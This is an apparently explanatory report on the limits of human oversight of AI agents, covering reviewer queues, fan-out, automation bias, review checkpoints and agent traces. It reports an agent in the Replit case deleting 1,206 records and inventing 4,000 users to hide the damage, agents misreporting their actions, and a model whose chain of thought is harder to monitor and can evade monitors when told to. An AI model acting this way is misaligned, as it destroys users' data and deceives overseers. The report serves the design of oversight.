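With the end-to-end system, she has the video and the path. She can edit the van out of the video to see whether the path changes. But she can't easily tell whether the network failed to detect the cyclist, expected the cyclist to go straight on, or learned to pass too close. It is also harder to correct only this error, because retraining the network to fix this case may change its behaviour in others.

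The end-to-end system may still be the better driver. A list of objects omits anything the designers had no field for, such as the cyclist's glance over a shoulder before the swerve, while a single network can learn to use it. Training the whole system together also tunes its early layers to what matters for driving, whereas a separately trained perception stage may devote capacity to distant parked cars because they count equally in its test score. Modular planners also tend to treat the object list as fact, so if perception misses the cyclist, the car will hit them even if every later stage works perfectly.

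Several designs try to keep both advantages by producing intermediate outputs that people can read.

| Design | What an engineer can inspect | Does the path depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stages | Objects and predicted movements | Yes |
| Single network | Sensor data and final path | No intermediate output |
| Single network with added displays | Objects and movements decoded from internal states | Not necessarily |
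| Stages trained together, passing objects and internal states | Objects and movements | Partly |
| Network that also writes an explanation | A sentence such as "slowing for cyclist" | Not necessarily |

The last column matters most to an overseer. The object list can show the cyclist in the right place even if the part of the network that chooses the path doesn't use the list. The engineer can test this by changing the cyclist's position in the list and rerunning the rest of the system. If the path never changes, the list is a side product, like LatentMAS's debug text. It may still help the engineer spot faults in perception, but it is weak evidence about why the car acted as it did.

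Designers can also leave the network unreadable and have a separate program reject any path that comes within, say, a metre of a detected object. This program doesn't require an explanation of the network's path, but it needs its own way of detecting objects, so the designers have to bring back part of the modular system. If it uses the network's object list instead, it will miss any cyclist the network missed.

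### Written reasoning as evidence

Readable text may not be as informative as this section has assumed so far. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A model can produce a plausible chain of thought that leaves out what influenced its decision, just as a driving network can output "slowing for cyclist" when it was responding to a shadow. In such cases, an overseer who accepts a slower system to keep the text may learn less from it than expected.

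According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper whose authors included several OpenAI researchers called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents. Evidence from OpenAI's newest released model, GPT-6 Astra, supports the claim that they are fragile. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, a longer safety document, as calling the decrease in monitorability substantial.

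The system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability narrowly, as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. A model can therefore become less monitorable without misbehaving more often, and OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The findings that Astra can evade monitors come largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to try. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is plausible, because a model that has to write out its working to solve a hard problem can't leave much of it out. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and even OpenAI concludes that overseers need methods beyond reading the chain of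 thought.

Changes in model design could leave people with less text to read. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's looped design, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without writing anything down. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable. The trade-off is the same as with LatentMAS, but within one model.

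The unreliability of written reasoning only partly weakens the case for text links between agents. A chain of thought may be misleading evidence about why a model acted. A message to another agent may be too, but if the two agents have no other connection, it is also what the receiver acts on. Suppose the matching agent writes "account number confirmed against the signed order" without having opened the order. The sentence misrepresents what the agent did, but it accurately records what the approving agent was told. It also contains a specific claim that the clerk can check against the order and the record of which files the matching agent opened. If the agent had passed a cache instead, the clerk could still open the order and the record, but wouldn't know which claim to check.

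## How many decisions a person can review

Even a readable message takes time to check. If a clerk needs two minutes to compare a claim such as "account number confirmed against the signed order" with the order itself, the clerk can check 30 claims an hour. Every added review step takes up some of that same hour. Once the clerk has no time to spare, another approval step makes all the reviews later or more superficial, and the system can end up with less oversight than before.

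### Waiting in a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a way to estimate the delay. If one reviewer can handle μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the mean time from a request's arrival to the decision is

1 / (μ − λ) hours.

For a clerk who can handle 30 requests an hour, the results are as follows.

| Requests an hour | Share of time busy | Mean time to a decision | Undecided after 30 minutes |
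|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 61% |

Suppose the company starts at 24 requests an hour and adds a gate that produces five more. The clerk still has a little spare time, but getting a decision now takes six times as long because requests arrive unevenly. The clerk can't use a quiet ten minutes to review requests that haven't arrived yet, and someone who is busy 97% of the time takes hours to clear the backlog from a busy spell.

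At an approval gate, this backlog only delays payments. If the system instead holds each payment for 30 minutes and then releases it unless the clerk objects, 61% of payments go out before the clerk has decided, though the clerk is still officially responsible for them. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so.

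The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most reviews are short and a few are very long (an exponential distribution), and that one person takes them in order without a break. At 30 or more requests an hour, the queue tends to keep growing, so the formula gives no average. The mean time would be shorter if reviews varied less in length. At 24 requests an hour, it would be six minutes instead of ten if every review took exactly two minutes.

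Requests from agents that share a data source are unlikely to arrive independently, which makes backlogs worse. Suppose a bad update to the supplier file causes 60 invoices to fail their checks at once, while the usual 24 requests an hour keep coming. The clerk, who can review 30 requests an hour, reduces the backlog by only six an hour and needs ten hours to clear it.

A second, equally fast clerk sharing the same queue would cut the mean time at 29 requests an hour from 60 minutes to about 2.6. Each clerk would then be idle about half the time. That idle time lets them absorb a burst of requests, though a manager looking for savings might well question it.

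### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have approached the problem from the other side, by asking how many machines one person can look after if each needs help now and then. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring its performance back up. If an agent works acceptably for 10 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can attend to 10/2 + 1 = 6 agents, giving each two minutes in every 12.

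Coupling affects how many agents a person can serve mainly by changing neglect time, which is how long an agent can safely be ignored. If the paying agent sends money within a second of approval, a mistake by the matching agent does harm almost immediately, so the matching agent's neglect time is short. Holding payments in an overnight queue could extend it to hours, if someone checks the queue. When neglect time falls from 10 minutes to two, the same person can serve only two agents.

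Both quantities are hard to measure. Olsen and Goodrich suggest placing a robot at a random spot with a random goal and timing how long it makes progress. But in their experiments, people often stepped in before the robot stalled, for example because they saw it heading into a dead end. Timing the gaps between instructions accounts for this, but the result then depends on how much the person trusts the robot. Interaction time consists mostly of thinking, which an observer can't time directly. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured how long robots stayed active and how many a person could run, then used the equation to calculate the interaction effort.

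A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without making it more useful, and a robot that can work alone for an hour may need such elaborate instructions that it takes more attention overall. Interaction effort also rises with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one is doing, so the figure of six is optimistic.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting for attention:

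fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With three minutes of waiting, the person in the example can serve 10/5 + 1 = 3 agents instead of six. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. (A vehicle also waits while the operator works out what to do, but the formula counts this as interaction.)

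In an experiment to see which kind of waiting matters most, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on missions against air defences. The participants used one of four versions of the software. The simplest displayed the schedule as a table of text, and the most automated armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The mean wait was 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds for an operator to notice a problem. Failure to notice made up 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

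When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time, the predicted capacity fell by 36% for the most automated version and by up to 67% for the others. One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the study suggests that adding a display meant to help can distract people when the screen is already crowded.

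The formula gives an upper limit and assumes that the vehicles are alike and independent. Waiting time also depends on the number of agents, so a company can't measure it with four and assume the same figure for eight. Having agents stop and ask for help would remove much of the unnoticed waiting, but each question would join the clerk's queue. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, which is 21 requests an hour for a clerk who can handle 30.

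### Why reviewers miss rare errors

A clerk who reaches every request in time can still judge some of them wrongly. Signal detection theory separates two reasons for this: how well the clerk can tell wrong requests from correct ones, and how suspicious a request must look before the clerk rejects it. A clerk who raises that threshold will reject fewer correct requests but approve more wrong ones.

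In the simplest version of the theory, each request gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions follow a bell curve, and wrong requests look d standard deviations more suspicious on average than correct ones. If a share p of requests is wrong, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should reject a request when it looks more suspicious than the average correct one by at least

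d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d.

This threshold rises as errors become rarer. With d at 2, the results are as follows.

| Share of requests that are wrong | Wrong requests caught | Correct requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. When 99% of requests are correct, even a suspicious one is probably fine, so approving it is usually right. Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the prevalence effect. Real reviewers can learn from experience that requests are nearly always correct, even though they don't calculate a threshold.

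Requiring approval for more requests can therefore lead a reviewer to catch fewer errors, even if the reviewer never gets tired. Suppose the clerk reviews 50 unusual payments a day, five of them wrong, and catches 2.3 of the errors on average. The company then adds 450 routine payments a day, all of them correct. Errors now make up 1% of the requests, and the clerk catches about one every two days.

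The clerk could compensate by caring more about misses than about false alarms. If missing a wrong payment is 99 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best threshold at an error rate of 1% is the same as in the first row of the table. Out of 1,000 requests, the clerk would then catch about eight of the ten wrong ones and reject 157 correct ones. A manager who wants to catch this many wrong requests has to accept the false alarms, and should tell the clerk so.

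More reliable agents are still better. In the table, lowering the error rate from 10% to 1% reduces undetected errors from 5.4% of all requests to 0.9%, although the clerk catches a smaller share of the errors. The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that the reviewer's skill stays constant. Cummings and Mitchell point out that people can lose track of a situation through boredom and complacency as well as overload.

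### Automation bias

Reviewers may also rely on the wrong evidence. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes automation bias as a tendency to trust automated outputs too much and to stop maintaining an independent understanding of the task. If the clerk's screen shows a green tick beside "account matched", the clerk may treat the tick as a reason to approve the payment, even though they are supposed to verify the match themselves.

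In signal detection terms, this lowers d. A clerk has some chance of seeing a difference when comparing the invoice with the signed order, but almost none when looking only at the tick, because the same tick appears whether the matching agent is right or wrong. The bias can also lead a clerk to reject a correct invoice because an agent flagged it.

Even a rested and conscientious reviewer can have automation bias, so shorter shifts won't necessarily cure it. A second reviewer who sees the same tick may not help much. Reid and colleagues distinguish automation bias from decision fatigue, in which repeated requests for approval wear down scrutiny until people approve by reflex. They add that reviewers can become overloaded long before any particular failure gets past them, so a clean record is poor evidence that the reviews are working.

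### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, included reviewer fatigue in a model of an approval gate. An automatic guard gives each action that a coding agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions with scores at or above a chosen threshold go to a human reviewer, and the rest run without review. Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 actions by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Most of the 125 were deliberately hard to judge, such as installing an unfamiliar software package. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model scored the others.

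The model's reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C reviews and then declines. On review number ℓ, the chance of a correct decision about a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C at 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions. The share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches then falls to 60% by the 45th action and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions that the guard should escalate to the reviewer.

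| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, escalating every action is less safe than escalating about two thirds of them. Each safe action in the queue tires the reviewer a little, so removing safe actions lets the reviewer reach the dangerous ones sooner and less tired. Reviewing a dangerous action is still safer than letting it skip review, because even an exhausted reviewer has a 20% chance of catching it.

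This works only if the guard can sometimes tell risky actions from safe ones. If it chose at random, escalating everything would be best in this model, because every extra review would add some chance of a catch. Turan's guard was weak, and before the model included fatigue, the best policy was to escalate almost everything when a missed "block" action counted as 50 times as bad as a needless escalation. Even with fatigue included, the best policy sends about 80 actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25.

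No human reviewers took part. The guard's scores came from running a real language model, but Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a person might after a break. Turan counts the 52 actions that needed approval as dangerous, although a careful reviewer might rightly approve many of them. Turan presents the finding as a modelling result that should motivate a study of real reviewers, and the percentages shouldn't guide the choice of threshold until that study is done.

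Turan also used simulated reviewers to test whether people would agree about which actions are risky. A language model labelled the 125 actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. If real reviewers differ as much, the number of rejected requests will depend heavily on who is on duty.

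### From approving to interrupting

Usage records show how people supervise agents in practice, though they don't measure fatigue directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

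Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from checking each step in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the data don't measure how many errors users caught. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. A rise in interruptions could therefore reflect impatience as well as vigilance. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the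 start.

On Anthropic's public API, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex work. Individual actions therefore receive less human attention on the tasks where errors are probably hardest to spot. Claude classified the data, and people may have reviewed some of the work later, outside Anthropic's view.

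Agents can help decide when a person should review their work. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Even well-chosen questions can overwhelm reviewers if many agents ask them at once.

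### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that they are making the safest choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, and their requests arrived in a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog. Some of the delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

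On an ordinary day, the taxis' questions are mostly unrelated, so a fairly small staff can answer them all. The power cut linked the questions, because every car in the affected area depended on the same kind of signal. Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the number of people answering them. As a hypothetical example, if 300 cars asked within a few minutes and ten people needed two minutes for each answer, the last car would wait about an hour.

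The gate was also less safe than it looked, because it was safe only when waiting was harmless. An invoice can wait a while without harm, but a taxi waiting at a junction obstructs traffic, possibly including an ambulance. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. It responded to the December failure by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The cars should therefore send fewer requests, with a general rule replacing some human judgements about particular junctions. Waymo's account doesn't include how often the confirmations had prevented a mistake, so an outsider can't judge from it how much safety the change gives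 up.

### Measuring a reviewer's capacity

An organisation can look for overload before an emergency reveals it. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. They also recommend tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time per decision, and the percentages of requests escalated, decisions overridden by reviewers, and planted errors caught. Some of these measures are misleading on their own, as a hypothetical comparison for the invoice clerk shows.

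| Measure | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest request | 45 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time spent on each decision | 2 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Requests overridden | 4% | 1% |
| Planted errors caught | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

A manager who sees only the first row will conclude that the clerk has caught up with the work. The other rows suggest that the clerk did this by reading less. Faster decisions could also come from practice, and a lower override rate could mean that the agents have improved. Planted errors help to separate these explanations because the company knows the right decision in each planted case. But twenty is a small sample. A clerk who catches 16 of them could have a true catch rate from about 58% to 92%, so the company should repeat the test before drawing firm conclusions from the fall in errors caught.

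The number of planted errors also affects the result. If real errors make up 1% of requests and the company plants enough to raise the error rate to 10%, the reviewer in the signal detection example will catch 46% of errors instead of 10%. The test will overstate how well the clerk does on a normal day, although the clerk may also catch more real errors during the test. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, and the system has to withdraw any that the clerk approves before the company pays them.

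Reid and colleagues also suggest using past cases. Reviewers first establish the right answers with plenty of time and resources, and the organisation then compares these with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. This estimates more directly how much the workload reduces what they catch, though a person who remembers a case from the first round shouldn't judge it in the second.

Reid and colleagues say that when the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Organisations can also send fewer kinds of decision to people, but then they have to choose which kinds. A company might set the clerk's limit at 21 requests an hour and have the orchestrator stop accepting low-priority invoices whenever the load exceeds it. This deliberately couples the agents' pace to the clerk's. If the clerk calls in sick, those payments stop,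 and the company finds out that morning that it has nobody to review them.

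## Where to put oversight points and what the reviewer sees

If the clerk can handle only 21 requests an hour, the company has to decide at what point in the agents' work to ask for a review. The clerk could read a plan before an agent starts, check on the agent while it works, approve the last step before something irreversible happens, or review the results afterwards.

### Four moments for review

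Suppose the supplier file contains duplicates, and the company asks an agent to merge them, move unpaid invoices to the surviving records and pay whatever is overdue. Northgate Ltd and Northgate Services Ltd are unrelated firms, but their similar names make them look like duplicates.

| Moment | What the clerk can catch | What it is too late to change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | A plan to match suppliers by name alone | Nothing |
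| During the work | The merging of the two Northgates | The time already spent on steps that relied on it |
| Before payment | A payment to the wrong Northgate | Most of the work, which the agent must redo |
| After payment | Complaints, and patterns across many payments | Money the bank can't recover |

Errors in a plan take only a few seconds of typing to correct, but reviewing the plan reveals only planning errors. If the plan sensibly has the agent match suppliers by tax number and the agent then misreads one, the plan contained no error for the clerk to find. A check before payment can catch errors from every earlier step, provided they are visible in the payment request. A request to "pay Northgate $9,200" looks right whichever firm the agent has selected. After payment, the clerk has the most evidence but is least able to correct an error, although holds and rollback can restore some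 of that ability.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that offers all four kinds of review. An orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. It asks the user about anything unclear in the request, then writes a plan in plain-language steps, which the user can edit and must accept before work starts. While the agents work, the user can watch the browser, pause the task or take over. The system asks for approval before high-stakes actions, and at the end the user can review the actions that led to the answer. In one example, an employee booking a shuttle to work corrects the booking link in the plan, picks a different seat during the task, approves the booking, and then checks the agents' actions to make sure they booked the right shuttle.

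The designers also had to decide when the agents should interrupt the user. The orchestrator treats the user as another member of the team and uses a short description to decide which steps to hand over. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the description so that the system asks only for clarification or help, and only after the other agents have failed. They chose the wording through informal use of the system because they had no record of the right moments to interrupt. The rule spares the user many questions, but it works only if the agents detect their own failures. An agent that merges the two Northgates gets no error message and so has no reason to ask for help.

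### Judging a plan

Plan review lets people supply knowledge that the agent lacks. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a laptop charger and sees a plan to look on Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger, and can correct the step. A user without that knowledge can only judge whether the plan looks sensible, and language models write plans that look sensible even when they are wrong.

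*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examines how taking part in an agent's planning and execution affected people's trust and the results. The study gave 248 participants an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment. The six everyday tasks had different levels of risk and included booking a flight and making a credit card payment.

Participants could repair imperfect plans and correct errors during execution, which improved the results. However, taking part didn't make them better at judging which results to trust, possibly because plausible plans misled them. Their involvement also took a lot of mental effort, lowered their confidence in their decisions, and made the plan worse in some tasks. He et al. conclude that designers should fit people's involvement to the task and the user. Because the researchers chose the tasks,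 participants probably had fewer preferences to add than someone planning a real trip, so the study may understate the benefit of plan review.

People also have to decide how much of the method to specify. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology lab that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. The lab's researchers disagreed about how detailed their prompts should be. A sparse prompt left the agent to choose a method, possibly a bad one. A detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution", as the project's supervisor put it, so success would reflect the prompt-writer's knowledge. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed one used more tokens and so cost more. The clerk has a similar problem with the supplier file, because writing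 a rule for every possible duplicate would take much of the effort the agent was supposed to save.

### Checking a 30-step task

A simple calculation shows how much checks during the work can save. Suppose a task has 30 steps, each with a 2% chance of error, and every step builds on the ones before it. Any work after an error is then wasted. Each check finds every error, and the agent redoes the work from the faulty step onwards. If p is the chance of error and L is the number of steps between checks, the average number of steps wasted in each segment is

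L − (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − p)^L] / p.

The part after the first minus sign is the average number of good steps before an error. In a single segment of 30 steps, that average is 22.3, so with one check at the end the agent wastes an average of 7.7 steps. With checks after steps 15 and 30, it wastes 2.2 steps in each half, or 4.4 in total. These figures ignore new errors the agent might make while redoing the lost steps.

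| Evenly spaced checks | Steps wasted | Steps wasted plus time spent on checks | Tasks that end with an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 11.2 | 1.4% |
| 30 | 0.6 | 30.6 | 0.5% |

Each added check saves less because the waste depends on how many steps can run after an error before the next check. Going from one check to two halves that number and saves 3.3 steps. A third check saves only 1.3 more, and going from 10 checks to 30 saves 0.6 for 20 extra interruptions. Three checks are the best choice in the table if a check takes as long as one step, as the third column assumes, but two are better if it takes twice as long.

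The last column shows what happens if each check has a 20% chance of missing an error. Adding checks then has a second benefit, because a later check may find an error that an earlier one missed. But an error missed at step 15 ruins another 15 steps before anyone has a second chance to find it.

These percentages also assume that each check is an independent chance to notice the error. If the clerk reads a summary that omits the relevant detail, checking the same summary again won't reveal the error. If a fifth of errors were hidden this way, about 9% to 11% of tasks would end with an undetected error, regardless of the number of checks. Changing what the clerk sees would help the company more than adding checks.

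The benefit of checking during the work also depends on coupling. If the 30 steps were 30 unrelated invoices, an error in one would waste only that step. The average waste would be 0.6 steps even with a single check at the end, so interrupting the agent would not reduce it.

### Choosing when to interrupt

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, used this trade-off to develop a method for scheduling checks. They first watched eight people use three commercial or open-source agents on five tasks. When the final result looked wrong, people usually read from the start until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

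The decision model follows the same pattern. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = C + P × T*(j) + Σ q(m) × [D(m) + R(m, j) + T*(m − 1)].

C is the time the user needs for the check, and P is the chance that all the new steps are correct. T*(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. The sum covers every step m where the first error might be. For each one, q(m) is the chance that the first error is at step m, D(m) is the time to find and explain it, and R(m, j) is the time to redo steps m to j. The program works backwards from the last step, choosing the best next check from each point. Each step can have its own error rate and times. In a simulated 16-step task with four unreliable steps in the middle, the model placed its checks closer together there.

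To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues asked 48 people to supervise a simulated agent on online shopping (8 steps), image editing (12 steps) and a cooking game (16 steps). Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The error was in the same place both times.

| | Time saved by the model's checks |
|---|---|
| Shopping | 17.4% |
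| Image editing | 7.5% |
| Cooking game | 15.6% |
| All tasks | 13.5% |
| Error early in the task | About 29% |
| Error in the middle | About 2% |
| Error late in the task | 4.5% lost |

Overall, the average time fell from 265 seconds to 229. Participants spent more time on checks in total, but each check took 38% less time because there were fewer steps to review. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. The result for late errors makes sense because the check at the end would have found them almost as soon.

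The 13.5% figure is probably too high for everyday use, since every trial in that comparison contained an error. Based on the accuracy figures behind the schedules, an agent would complete about a third of such tasks without an error, and on those tasks extra checks would only add time. The user study also compared the schedule only with checking at the end, so it can't show that people need a model to choose when to check. In separate simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best schedule that placed checks at random.

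The model assumes that users recognise an error when they reach it, but in the earlier observations, people failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. The model also counts only time, so it is unsuitable on its own for payments or deletions. For a 16-step image-editing task, the model's schedule has a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70% or fewer of its steps right, but only one at the end if it gets 99% right. At 99%, about 15% of tasks would still contain an error. That may be acceptable for a picture, which the agent can edit again, but not for a transfer of $50,000. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

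### Approved steps, unauthorised outcome

Checking each risky action beforehand can still fail to prevent harm that comes from a combination of actions. Huang argues this using the Replit case, in which an investor had spent days building a software prototype on a database of contacts. He had written his main restrictions for the agent in capital letters. The agent did well enough for eight days, but on the ninth it deleted 1,206 executive records and invented 4,000 users to cover up the damage.

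Huang distinguishes the task a person authorises, the operations an agent carries out, and the outcome. The investor authorised the task of building a database. The agent chose the operations, each plausible on its own, and none triggered a stop. The outcome was a loss of data that nobody had authorised. According to Huang, a log of such a project could show 47 approvals and give no sign of where they were leading.

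The argument is stronger than the example. Huang relies on a report by *Fortune* and doesn't list the operations, and an approval gate could have recognised the deletion of over a thousand records as dangerous by itself. The supplier file shows the mechanism better. Suppose the clerk receives these requests over the course of an afternoon:

- merge "Northgate Services Ltd" into "Northgate Ltd";
- move three unpaid invoices to the surviving record;
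- delete the empty record;
- use the more recent of the two bank accounts;
- pay $9,200 to Northgate.

The clerk could reasonably approve all five requests. Merging duplicates is the agent's job, the invoices have to be moved somewhere, deleting an empty record seems harmless, and the newer account number is usually the right one. But together, the requests send one firm's money to another and delete the record that would have revealed the mistake.

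A better final request would describe the combined effect: "Pay $9,200 to the account of Northgate Ltd for three invoices issued by Northgate Services Ltd. The agent merged these firms at 2:10 p.m." The clerk would have only one more sentence to read and could see the mismatch. To produce this request, the system has to track what has changed since the file was last known to be correct, as well as describe the next action.

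Some software tools ask users to approve a desired end state before the agent writes any code. Huang also cites a proposal from Google DeepMind that people should delegate a task only if software can verify its outcome. This would suit the payment, because a program can compare the firm on the invoice with the owner of the account. But it would rule out many tasks that people want agents for, such as finding a good hotel, where the right outcome is partly a matter of taste.

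A gate must also be able to stop the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) contrasts an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next, with an advisory review, which can record a rejection but still leaves the agent able to go ahead. The investor's instructions in capital letters were weaker than an advisory review, since they only asked the agent to restrain itself. Discussing a database incident, Jarmak notes that a warning in the prompt removes none of the agent's capabilities. Withdrawing its permission to delete records would have removed that capability.

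### What people miss in a trace

Reviewers at any of these points depend on what the screen shows them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of what people notice in Magentic-UI's traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the initial study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Of the attempts that finished, one of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten searches for tuna recipes and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected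 the price. Only two participants noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

The agent's own account could also be wrong. The log of one pizza order listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. In the observations by Zhou and colleagues, an AI travel agent reported clicking on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th. Screenshots are useful because they don't depend on the agent's description of what it did. But participants found the combined text and screenshots long and repetitive, particularly when they returned to a task after doing something else.

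Some people changed their minds about what they wanted. Several added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, and one considered five of the six relevant recipes good enough. A plan approved at the start can't include preferences people form later, so someone who knows those preferences still has to look at the result.

For the next study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand and asked people to judge finished tasks.

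| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart presented the process most clearly and did worst. The list showed which requirements the answer met and what the agent had assumed, so gaps were easier to spot. However, each design was used with different tasks, so task difficulty could partly explain the differences.

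The final study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. For four answers, they used a copy of the Magentic-UI trace. For the other four, they used a new interface that added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to its evidence in the trace. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Original trace | New interface |
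|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

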